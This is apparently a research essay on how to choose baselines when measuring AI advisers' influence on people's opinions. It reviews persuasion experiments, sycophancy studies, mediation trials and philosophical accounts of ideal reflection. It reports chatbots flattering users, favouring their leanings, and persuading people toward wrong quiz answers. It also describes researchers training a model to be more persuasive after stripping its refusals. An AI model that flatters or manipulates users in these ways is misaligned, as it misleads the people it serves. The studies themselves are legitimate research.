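Both figures are correct, but they treat speed and volume differently. The 4.1 includes their effect, because they are part of the adviser people use. The 0.0 comes from holding them equal, and it shows that the AI was no better than the debaters when it couldn't write a lot quickly. It doesn't show that a developer's product is no more influential than a human expert, because the products on sale don't have that restriction. For someone deciding whether to replace human advisers, the NIH panel's advice about therapies of different lengths applies, and the difference in speed and volume should stay in the comparison.

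The matched comparison is more useful for finding out why the AI was more persuasive. Slowing the AI down reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasion. But the constraint also made the AI seem more human and less enjoyable to talk to. The researchers changed reply length and delay together, so the result can't show which mattered more.

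Matching each message also did not equalise the whole conversation. The slowed AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the coached debaters' averaged 4.7. Multiplying these by the average message lengths (55 and 59 words) gives about 350 words from the AI and 280 from the debater. The human pace also depended partly on the software, which stopped persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply and blocked them from pasting in text, whereas a working canvasser could paste in a prepared answer.

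| What the researcher holds equal | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The effect of talking to the AI instead of a human |
| Length of the session | The AI's advantage when people have a fixed amount of time |
| Total number of words | The AI's advantage word for word |
| Words and seconds per message | The AI's advantage at a human pace |

### Persuaders in a quiz with right answers

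Political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so the experiments above can't show whether people ended up closer to the truth. Liu and colleagues instead gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each, including trivia and forecasts, and paid them for correct answers. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they were promoting.

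People chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human. The difference of 7.6 percentage points has an interval from 4.7 to 10.6. The effect on accuracy depended on which answer the persuader promoted:

| Condition | Correct when the persuader promoted the right answer | Correct when the persuader promoted the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
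| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Human persuaders raised accuracy by about 8 points on some questions and lowered it by about 8 on others. The two results also average 70.2%, so a researcher who pooled all the questions would wrongly conclude that the human persuaders had no influence on accuracy. Claude raised accuracy by 4.4 points more than the humans did when leading people to the truth, and lowered it by 7.3 points more when leading them away from it.

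Liu and colleagues did not equalise message length, and Claude wrote about 70 words per question while the humans wrote about 14. Claude's lead also depended on the length of the quiz, because it started at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point with each further question. People became more resistant to Claude after seeing it argue for an answer they were confident was wrong, but this did not happen with human persuaders.

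A revised version of the paper adds a second experiment, with the model DeepSeek v3. It had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment, using only the question types that both experiments shared. People chose the promoted answer 62.6% of the time with DeepSeek and 59.3% with humans, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek had a clear lead only when promoting wrong answers, which people chose 34.7% of the time with DeepSeek and 28.2% with humans. Even this is weaker evidence than the Claude result, because participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments. Liu and colleagues now draw a more cautious conclusion, describing the superiority of AI persuaders as "conditional rather than universal".

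### Persuading and advising

In all of these experiments, the researchers gave the human a conclusion to promote and paid for success. An adviser's job is to help the person who asks. A librarian, for example, earns the same however a visitor votes, and she may explain both sides, ask what the visitor cares about, or leave the visitor's view as it was. The experiments therefore measure how far humans can move people when they try to persuade them, but the argument from accepted influence depends on how far teachers, doctors and counsellors move people when they are trying to help. The AI's lead over humans could be larger or smaller when both are helping, and experiments with persuaders cannot show which.

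*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) compared GPT-4's advice with advice from 51 people, who wrote in favour of a selfish or an unselfish choice. To encourage convincing texts, the researchers offered writers £2 if a reader saw and followed their advice. The comparison is fair, but the human baseline consists of persuaders, even though their texts are called advice.

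Studying advice also requires a different outcome measure from studying persuasion. A persuader is assigned a direction, so the average movement in that direction captures the effect. Since an adviser has no assigned direction, movements in opposite directions can cancel in the average. Researchers should therefore also compare the average size of movements, regardless of direction, with and without assistance.

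### When both sides try to help

Several experiments have compared AI advice on moral questions with advice that participants believed came from a human. In the first study in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), 189 people in the UK considered six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle after finding a buyer who would pay more. They read four sentences of advice recommending either the selfish or the generous option, and marked what should be done on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy.

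Judgements differed by about 13 points between people who read selfish advice and people who read generous advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. This is weak evidence that the author does not matter, because the reported statistics imply that the label could have changed the effect of the advice by between about −13 and 9 points. Since the advice was identical whichever author was named, the study also can't show whether a real philosopher would have given different or more influential advice.

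*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports the same gap between trust and influence. Its 6,896 participants in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, yet tended to adjust their judgements toward the AI's advice. A researcher who measured only trust would underestimate the AI's influence.

*Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models* (Kaphingst, Kohlmann and colleagues, 2024) compared a chatbot with certified genetic counsellors in a trial of 3,073 patients whose family history made them eligible for genetic testing. The researchers randomly assigned patients to be invited either to talk to a counsellor, usually by telephone, or to use the chatbot, whose script was based on what counsellors normally explain. Before the trial, they set an equivalence margin of 5 percentage points for the share of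 patients who completed a test.

| Outcome | Chatbot | Counsellor | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the chat or appointment | 25.7% | 23.8% | 2.0 (−1.1 to 5.0) |
| Ordered a test | 15.0% | 18.1% | −3.1 (−5.7 to −0.5) |
| Completed a test | 12.3% | 13.6% | −1.3 (−3.7 to 1.1) |

The interval for completed tests fits inside the margin, so Kaphingst and colleagues conclude that the two services were equivalent on this outcome. But the margin is wide for something so uncommon. A fall from 13.6% to 8.6% would only just reach the margin's limit, even though it would mean that over a third fewer patients got tested. The trial did not establish equivalence for test orders, which were more common in the counsellor group.

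The differences measure the effect of being assigned to a service, which is useful to a hospital choosing between the two, but most patients never used either one. For every 100 completed conversations, patients ordered 58 tests in the chatbot group and 76 in the counsellor group. Counsellors may have had more influence on the patients they reached, or people willing to keep an appointment may have been keener on testing from the start. Staff also contacted chatbot patients to confirm their decisions about testing, so both groups had some human contact.

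A small pilot shows that the comparison depends heavily on how patients reach the human adviser. In *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*, 11 of 15 patients offered a chatbot had a genetic test, compared with 1 of 13 who received enhanced usual care. Only one patient in the usual-care group asked for counselling before testing, so the pilot mostly compares the chatbot with a counsellor whom patients could have seen but did not. In the larger trial, by contrast, staff messaged and phoned patients to encourage them to book.

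*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. The human mediator was a randomly chosen member of each group, who received training and a bonus for writing statements that the others would prefer. The groups preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

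People can endorse a statement without changing their minds. Tessler and colleagues found that opinions within groups converged after AI mediation, but they compared this with people who exchanged views without a mediator, so the experiment does not show whether the AI moved opinions more than a human mediator would have. Tessler, Evans and colleagues later add in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that the AI needed seconds where the humans needed several minutes. They see its main promise in fast, fair mediation on a large scale, but this feature also weakens the argument from accepted human influence.

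In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute with a dissatisfied buyer played by an AI. Negotiations collapsed in 47% of cases with an AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with none. With about 50 disputes in each group, these differences could be due to chance, and the true gap between AI and human mediators could be anything from about 30 percentage points in the AI's favour to 8 in the humans'.

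Although the AI and human mediators had nearly the same instructions, the AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak and the humans at 7%. Hale and Gratch describe a common view that mediators should stay neutral and not impose a solution, and they suggest that AI mediators may lean toward proposing solutions. Counting agreements would credit the AI for its proposals without showing whether the parties wanted them. The human mediators were untrained crowd workers, so we can infer little from them about professional mediators.

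### Choosing the humans

To show that an AI's influence stays within accepted limits, a study should compare the AI with people whose influence society accepts, and should not select those people for their power to persuade. Tournament winners and champion debaters are a demanding test of an AI's ability, but using them to judge whether its influence is acceptable sets a lenient standard, because the more persuasive the humans are, the more ordinary the AI looks. A company defending its product therefore has a reason to hire the most persuasive experts it can find. Someone with no stake in the result should choose the humans and record the choice before the study begins.

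Moral questions are harder because people dispute who the experts are. A doctorate in philosophy shows familiarity with moral arguments, but many people would sooner consult a priest or a grandmother. Landes and colleagues also describe a long-running objection to relying entirely on someone else's moral advice, however wise, partly because it may limit a person's moral growth. If that objection is sound, matching a human's influence on a moral question does not make an AI's influence acceptable. Researchers can avoid choosing a single authority by asking participants, before assigning them to arms, whom they would normally consult. They can then recruit several kinds of adviser and compare the AI with each.

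Even experts of one kind may disagree. Suppose three experts in the invented case would bring people to 47, 55 and 63. The AI adviser, at 56, has a contrast of 9, 1 or −7 points, depending on which expert the researcher hired. As with placebos, averaging over several experts reduces the error. If experts vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, using 16 of them reduces the typical error to 2 points. Individual persuaders in the persuasion experiments differed little from others in their class, but they were all arguing for the same conclusions, so those experiments are a poor guide to how many experts to recruit.

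If each participant hears several experts argue, the baseline resembles a public debate more than a consultation, and the disagreement itself may make participants less certain.

The researcher must also decide what to tell participants about their partner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* left them uninformed, while Liu and colleagues told them that it could be a human or an AI. Hiding the partner's identity isolates the effect of what the adviser writes, but it doesn't match a setting such as a library, where visitors know whether they are talking to a machine. A researcher can measure both the effect of the text and the effect of what participants believe about its author by varying the real author and the stated author separately.

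| Who writes the messages | Participants believe it is a human | Participants believe it is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 55 | 53 |
| AI adviser | 58 | 56 |

With these invented figures, the 1-point difference between a human expert and an AI, each correctly identified, combines two larger effects. The AI's messages add 3 points, and knowing that an AI wrote them subtracts 2. If people came to trust AI as much as human experts, the difference would rise to 3 points without any change in the adviser. The drawback of this design is that it misleads half of the participants. Landes and colleagues, who varied the stated author, recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception.

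## Another model, or the same model tuned differently

Two chatbots can have the same chat window, speed and web access and still leave people with different views, because their developers trained or instructed them differently. If the baseline is a differently tuned model, the comparison measures the effect of those choices.

In the invented case, the adviser's effect relative to no assistance was 15 points, and the change in training accounted for 8 of them. The earlier version was therefore already moving people by 7 points:

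adviser − none = (adviser − earlier version) + (earlier version − none)

15 = 8 + 7

If the company reverses the change, the 8 points disappear and the 7 remain.

### Influence that both models share

As in the comparison with web search, any influence the two models share cancels out. Suppose people would average 41 with no assistance and 51 after talking to either the adviser or a rival company's model. The measured difference between the models is 51 − 51 = 0, although each moves people by 10 points. The adviser's developer could truthfully report that its model influences people no more than the rival does, and it could report the same if both models moved people by 30 points.

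Different models are likely to influence people in some of the same ways, because developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested 102 models from 17 companies on 60 opening messages, in each of which a user described a decision and said which way they were leaning. Every model, on average, raised more considerations in favour of the user's leaning than against it. Comparing any two of these models would hide whatever effect this shared tendency has on people.

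*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tendency in 11 models, which endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. The study also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

An experiment shows how a comparison between two models can miss such a tendency. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people often guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by 2. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1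 supplied the second and third sequences. All the sequences it was supposed to show fitted the true rule, but its instructions for choosing them varied.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from a fixed list | 29.5% | −56.8 |

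A fifth chatbot, which had instructions to praise people's thinking but none about choosing sequences, led 11.8% of its users to the rule.

The random sequences show that people could have done much better than they did with either the ordinary chatbot or the confirming one. If the study had included only the two chatbots, it would have found a difference of 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and a reader might have concluded that a chatbot that confirms people's guesses does no harm.

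Batista and Griffiths also tested whether the ordinary and confirming chatbots were equivalent, and concluded that they were. But their equivalence margin was 11.9 percentage points either way, about twice the ordinary chatbot's discovery rate, so a chatbot with three times that rate would still have counted as equivalent.

They explain the harm with a mathematical argument about an ideally rational person. Suppose she thinks rule A is 70% likely and rule B 30% likely, and she states a guess with those same probabilities. A confirming chatbot then draws its example from rule A 70% of the time and from rule B 30% of the time. This is exactly the mixture she already expected, so on average the examples leave her beliefs where they were:

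expected belief after the example = belief before it

But if the chatbot keeps drawing examples from her one stated guess, she becomes more confident in it, whether or not it is right. Examples drawn from the true rule would lead her toward that rule, provided she had considered it.

The random sequences are not a no-assistance baseline, because someone without a chatbot would have seen only 2-4-6. The study had no such group, so it can't show whether the ordinary chatbot was worse than no chatbot. The size of the fall in confidence is also somewhat uncertain, because 16.1% of the random-sequence group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group.

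### Choosing the comparison model

The comparison model can take several forms, and each one answers a different question.

| Comparison model | What the contrast estimates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier training stage | The effect of the later training | It misses whatever the earlier training had already added |
| The same model, told to be neutral | The effect of the adviser's slant or flattery | Someone has to decide what counts as neutral |
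| The same model, told to challenge the user | The gap between agreement and challenge | It doesn't show which of the two moved people |
| A competitor's model | The effect of using one product instead of the other | The products differ in too many ways to identify the cause |
| A pair told to argue opposite sides | How far instructions can move people | It doesn't show where people would be without either model |

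Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used both earlier training stages and a competitor's model as baselines. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, that had been altered to refuse fewer requests. They trained it in three stages, first on web pages promoting conspiracy theories and then on persuasive arguments. In the third stage, preference optimisation, they showed the model pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favour the more persuasive one.

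They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of these three stages, texts from GPT-4, or neutral texts. Each person read texts on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state, and rated their agreement before and after each one. All but the neutral texts were tailored to the reader's background and values.

| Source of the texts | Average change in agreement | Added by this stage |
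|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 | |
| After conspiracy training | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| After persuasion training as well | 0.178 | 0.076 |
| After preference optimisation as well | 0.185 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 | |

The change among the finished model's readers was more than three times the change among people who read neutral text. If the researchers had compared only the last two stages, they would have found a difference of 0.007 and might have reported that the finished model was no cause for concern. Of the 0.122 difference between the second stage and neutral text, 0.046 was already there after the first stage. If they had left out the model with conspiracy training alone, they might have credited persuasion training with the whole difference.

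The 0.007 estimate is also imprecise. The reported averages and standard deviations imply a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.06, so preference optimisation may have added nothing, or it may have added much of what persuasion training added. Dalmiere and colleagues took the preference pairs from the same collection of arguments they used for persuasion training, so the model may have had little new to learn from the last stage.

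An effect measured this way depends on the model's earlier training. The researchers needed the conspiracy training because the model otherwise still refused some requests to be persuasive. Their result therefore applies to a model that had already had this training, and persuasion training might affect an ordinary model differently.

The comparison with GPT-4 is harder to interpret. The finished model changed people's agreement by 0.13 more than GPT-4 did. But GPT-4 comes from another company and differs in size, training data and much else, so the gap can't be attributed to persuasion training. GPT-4 also had no more effect than neutral text, which is surprising because Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single message from the related model GPT-4o clearly changed people's opinions.

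### Models told to argue opposite sides

Researchers can also give the same model opposite goals. Before national elections in three countries, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that argued for one leading candidate or the other (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025). Participants rated their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

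| Election | Participants | Difference between the two sides (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canada, 2025 | 766 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Poland, 2025 | 523 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |

The Canadian and Polish figures cover only the AIs with the standard persuasive instructions. Other participants talked to an AI that had to argue without facts or evidence, and the difference between the two sides fell to about 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. This design works well for comparing persuasive methods because it measures how far each method separates two similar groups of people.

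Comparing two opposing sides with each other also requires fewer participants. If each side moves people 5 points toward its position, the difference between the two groups is 10 points, twice the difference between either group and an unpersuaded one. Detecting an effect twice as large with the same reliability takes only about a quarter as many participants.

But the contrast doesn't show where people would have been without the persuasion. In Canada, 0 meant the strongest preference for Mark Carney and 100 the strongest preference for Pierre Poilievre. After adjustment for first ratings, people averaged 34.1 if the AI had argued for Carney and 44.1 if it had argued for Poilievre. The 10-point difference is compatible with very different effects:

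| Average without persuasion (supposed) | Effect of the pro-Carney AI | Effect of the pro-Poilievre AI |
|---|---|---|
| 39.1 | 5 points toward Carney | 5 points toward Poilievre |
| 34.1 | None | 10 points toward Poilievre |
| 44.1 | 10 points toward Carney | None |
| 30.1 | 4 points toward Poilievre | 14 points toward Poilievre |

The last row is possible if the arguments for Carney backfired. Taking the midpoint of 39.1 as neutral assumes the two AIs were equally persuasive, which a researcher might want to test.

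Participants' first ratings aren't a sufficient baseline either. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that the conversations moved people toward their less preferred candidate, but regression to the mean would cause a small shift in that direction anyway. In Poland, some participants who had said they were 100% likely to vote gave lower figures after the conversation, which Lin and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean.

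The middle of the scale isn't a neutral point for measuring influence, and its meaning is unclear. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the referees Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu ask whether 50 means equal support for both candidates, equal dislike, or no interest in either.

Lin and colleagues combined this design with a control AI in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people with moderate views, support was 22.7 points higher after talking to an AI that argued for the proposal than after talking to one that argued against it. People with strong views talked to either a control AI or the AI that argued against their position. Compared with the control, the supportive AI raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points, and the opposing AI lowered support among strong supporters by 5.6 points.

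The study therefore measures the effect of persuasion in one direction for people with strong views, but only the distance between the two sides for people with moderate views. The 14.8 and 5.6 add up to about 20, close to 22.7, but they come from different people, so we can't use them to work out how the 22.7 divides between the two sides.

An election authority worried about the power of whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can directly use the measured difference in influence between chatbots instructed to support opposite sides. To find out whether a particular product favours a candidate, it would need to add two groups to the experiment, one using the product with its ordinary instructions and one having no political conversation.

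### An ordinary chatbot as the middle arm

The choice of comparison model matters especially in research on sycophancy, because ordinary chatbots are already somewhat sycophantic. A researcher who uses one as a neutral baseline measures only the effect of additional sycophancy.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* avoids this problem by including an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one and no conversation. The 1,510 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how much to invest in shares. They said which way they were leaning, had the conversation if there was one, and then decided. The researchers measured the gap between the average decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions. If AI pushes people further the way they already lean, the gap should widen.

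| Condition | Gap, in standard deviations | Difference from no conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 1.028 | |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.812 | −0.216 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 0.995 | −0.033 |

The ordinary chatbot brought people closer together, even though 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% did, and the gap between people was about the same as with no conversation. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people apart.

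Each arm prevents a different mistake. If the researchers had left out the no-conversation arm, they would have found that the more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap by 0.183 relative to the ordinary one, and readers could have concluded that AI flattery drives people to extremes. But that effect only offsets most of the benefit of an ordinary conversation:

more sycophantic − none = (more sycophantic − ordinary) + (ordinary − none)

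−0.033 = 0.183 − 0.216

Without the ordinary chatbot, the study would have compared the more sycophantic chatbot with no conversation and found almost no difference. Sycophancy would have looked harmless, and the study would not have shown that a less sycophantic chatbot brings people closer together.

Making the chatbot more sycophantic widened the gap. It should have narrowed the gap further if people see through flattery and react against it, as about 10% of the surveyed experts expected. Without the more sycophantic arm, it would have been easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that these experts were right, because a sycophantic chatbot had narrowed the gap.

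The researchers suggest that people learn useful information from the chatbot and allow for the amount of flattery they are used to. This would explain why extra sycophancy has an effect in the experiment, since participants weren't expecting it. It also fits the finding that the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who use AI at least weekly. If the researchers are right, the effect of a new tuning may shrink once people get used to it, and a company that tests a change for one day could overestimate its lasting influence. But the evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational.

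### Comparison models that push back

A comparison model that disagrees with people also influences them, so comparing it with a sycophantic model can overstate the effect of flattery. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half talked to a version instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half to a version instructed to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

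On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the agreeing model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than people who talked to the disagreeing model. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower. The paper describes the disagreeing model as non-sycophantic, but it was far from neutral.

The reported percentages imply that people rated themselves at about 5.2 after the AI agreed with them and 4.2 after it disagreed. If they would have rated themselves at 4.2 without any conversation, agreement caused the whole difference. If they would have rated themselves at 5.2, agreement had no effect and disagreement made them doubt themselves. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* similarly notes that this comparison doesn't identify the effect of talking to an AI relative to deciding without one. Adding a group that doesn't talk to an AI would show how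 much of the difference came from agreement and how much from disagreement, and adding a neutral model would show how much of it depends on agreement.

In a second experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a situation from a Reddit post and read a single response. The disagreeing responses were easier to justify here because they matched a stated standard, the Reddit community's judgment that each poster was in the wrong. The differences were larger than in the live conversations, at 2.04 points for feeling in the right and 1.45 points for willingness to repair the relationship. In the live conversations, nobody had judged who was at fault, and the disagreeing model had instructions to criticise even people who had behaved well.

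Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tried to separate the effects of agreement and disagreement. In their longest study, 1,364 Americans spent three weeks in one of four groups. Three groups had up to 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the fourth had none.

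The researchers had to construct the neutral version in two steps, because leaving out any instruction to agree was not enough. They generated a reply without instructions about what stance to take, then removed any remaining validation or affirmation. For the challenging version, they inserted a hidden earlier exchange in which the user asked the model to point out flaws in their reasoning.

The sycophantic group felt more certain of their views than the challenged group, but not detectably more certain than the neutral group. Without the neutral group, the study would have seemed to show that sycophancy makes people more certain. The neutral group's results make it also plausible that being challenged made people less certain. If the study had left out the challenged group, it would have found no detectable effect on certainty, and readers would not have known that a model's stance can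 affect it.

In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that talking once to a sycophantic model about an interpersonal conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than talking to a neutral model did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two results don't contradict each other. But Ibrahim and colleagues' result makes it more likely that criticism caused some of the 1.04-point difference.

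After three weeks, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Sycophancy may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral model may have raised it. The group without AI can't show which, because it completed only the first and last surveys and the researchers measured satisfaction in the surveys between them. If they had asked everyone the same weekly questions about their social lives, they could have distinguished the two explanations.

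Whether people like sycophancy also depends on the comparison. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. But participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results can be true because the ordinary chatbot already flattered its users, and people may prefer some flattery to none without wanting more than they already get.

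### Whether any model is neutral

A critic could object that there is no neutral model to compare with. Every answer includes some facts and leaves out others, and presenting several perspectives without taking sides is also a choice. If someone asks whether to leave a violent partner, a balanced answer withholds support that most people would think that person should receive. On a settled factual question, balance gives a false view too much credit.

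People also respond to whether a model seems neutral, apart from what it tells them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, when people perceived ChatGPT as politically biased, it was less able to persuade them of the consensus view among academic economists. Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI was neutral, although it had instructions to favour one candidate. If researchers describe only one of two models as neutral, the comparison therefore includes the effect of that description as well as the effect of the models' different answers.

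The objection matters when someone treats the comparison model as neutral and calls every departure from it bias. It doesn't affect engineers deciding whether to reverse a change in training, because they need to know how the two versions differ, and neither version has to be neutral for that.

One reply is to compare the adviser with several models and report every result. Suppose people in the invented case would average 44, 48, 52 and 59 after talking to four rival models. They average 56 after talking to the adviser, so the contrasts are 12, 8, 4 and −3 points. Reporting all four shows how much the result depends on the choice of rival, and prevents the company from publishing only the most flattering one.

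But the neutral point can lie outside the spread among models. All four rivals leave people above the 41 they would have reached with no assistance, so even the largest contrast between the adviser and a rival is smaller than the adviser's total effect of 15 points. Adding more rivals wouldn't help if they shared the same tendency, as the 102 models that favoured the user's leaning did. A researcher who wants to detect shared influence needs at least one arm without an AI adviser.

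Another reply is to publish the comparison model's instructions, so that readers can judge what "neutral" meant and other researchers can repeat the test. For a model like the one Ibrahim and colleagues built, this means publishing the instructions for both steps. Readers can then describe the result as the effect of affirmation relative to a particular way of removing it, even if they don't agree that the comparison model was neutral.

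Published instructions are not enough to reproduce a model's behaviour. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the same extra line of instructions had different effects on two models. The more sycophantic version of GPT-4o still brought people closer together, while the more sycophantic version of GPT-5.2 did not. Researchers should also record the exact model version and measure its behaviour, for example by counting how often it supports and opposes the user.

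A comparison model may also become unavailable. The same researchers were using Claude Sonnet 4 to rate other models' answers when its developer withdrew it partway through the project, and they had to switch to a newer version. A company that wants to compare future advisers with the same baseline should keep a working copy of the comparison model. Outside researchers can keep a copy too if they choose a model whose weights they can download.

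## What the person would conclude after careful reflection

Comparisons with a web search, an expert or another model show how much difference an adviser made, but judging whether people ended up with a view worth having requires measuring that view against what they would conclude after careful, well-informed reflection.

This baseline appeals partly because it separates the size of a shift from its merit. Suppose an adviser moves Anna's agreement with a claim from 40 to 70, and careful reflection would have taken her to 72. The same adviser moves Ben from 40 to 43, but reflection would have taken him down to 30. Anna's shift is ten times as large, but it brought her within 2 points of her considered view, while Ben's took him from 10 points away from his considered view to 13. By this measure, the adviser helped Anna and steered Ben, provided it engaged their reasoning.

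An experimenter who privately thinks the right answer is 60 also can't mark Anna and Ben against 60, because the standard for each of them is the answer they would reach themselves after careful reflection.

Philosophers developed versions of this idea long before anyone measured chatbots' influence, mostly to explain what makes an act right or a life good for someone. They disagree about what to improve in a person's thinking and whose judgement counts once it has improved.

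### From the ideal observer to the informed self

In a 1952 paper, Roderick Firth explained moral claims in terms of an imaginary judge, the ideal observer. A summary by the Swiss university EPFL lists this observer's traits as omniscience about nonmoral facts, omnipercipience (the power to imagine everything vividly), disinterestedness, dispassionateness, consistency, and normality in all other respects. The omniscience is limited to nonmoral facts because a theory that explains right and wrong by what the observer approves of can't also assume that the observer already knows right from wrong. Kawall explains that in such theories the observer's approval makes actions right, rather than just identifying which ones are.

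Firth's observer has no personal stake or history, so Anna and Ben would have the same target. This suits questions of right and wrong better than questions about how someone should live, and it no longer relies on the person's own view.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described "cognitive psychotherapy", in which people repeatedly and vividly confront their desires with the relevant facts, at moments when the facts can make a difference. He considered a desire rational if it survives this process. A student who wants to be a surgeon, for example, might stop wanting it after picturing the night shifts often enough.

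A fully informed person may want things that would be useless to the person they were before. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of a labourer with little schooling whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self wants to work on a hard problem, but this desire has little bearing on what would be good for the labourer.

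Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this by turning the informed self into an adviser. He imagines a person, A, and A+, who is A with full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. He then asks what A+ would want A to want in A's actual circumstances. In one of his examples, Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach, craves milk. He is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

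In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method that requires patience and consistency more than superhuman knowledge. He called it reflective equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as "working back and forth" between judgements about particular cases and the principles that seem to govern them. For example, someone may believe that a passer-by must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, and also that it is fine to buy such a suit instead of paying to save a child far away. If she can find no difference that matters between the two cases, she has to revise at least one of her beliefs.

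*Narrow* reflective equilibrium makes a person's existing views coherent. According to *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, the *wide* version also has the person consider rival moral outlooks and the philosophical arguments for them. When beliefs conflict, no rule determines which one to give up. According to Encyclopedia.com's article *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person decides by what seems most likely to be true after thorough reflection.

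The most ambitious version comes from Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposes goals for a very powerful AI. It starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. Fred's *decision* is A, but his *volition* is B, since he would have asked for B had he known. Yudkowsky extends this idea to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these extrapolated wishes where they agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, limits it to what most existing people, extrapolated in this way, would predictably want.

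| Account | What it improves | Whose judgement counts |
|---|---|---|
| Firth | Factual knowledge, imagination, impartiality, calm, consistency | An ideal observer, the same for everyone |
| Brandt | Information, vividly and repeatedly presented | The person, after the process |
| Railton | Information, imagination, skill in choosing means to ends | The person's informed self, advising the actual self |
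| Rawls | Consistency, time, exposure to rival views | The person doing the reflecting |
| Yudkowsky | Knowledge, speed of thought, character, shared growth | Everyone, where their extrapolated wishes agree |

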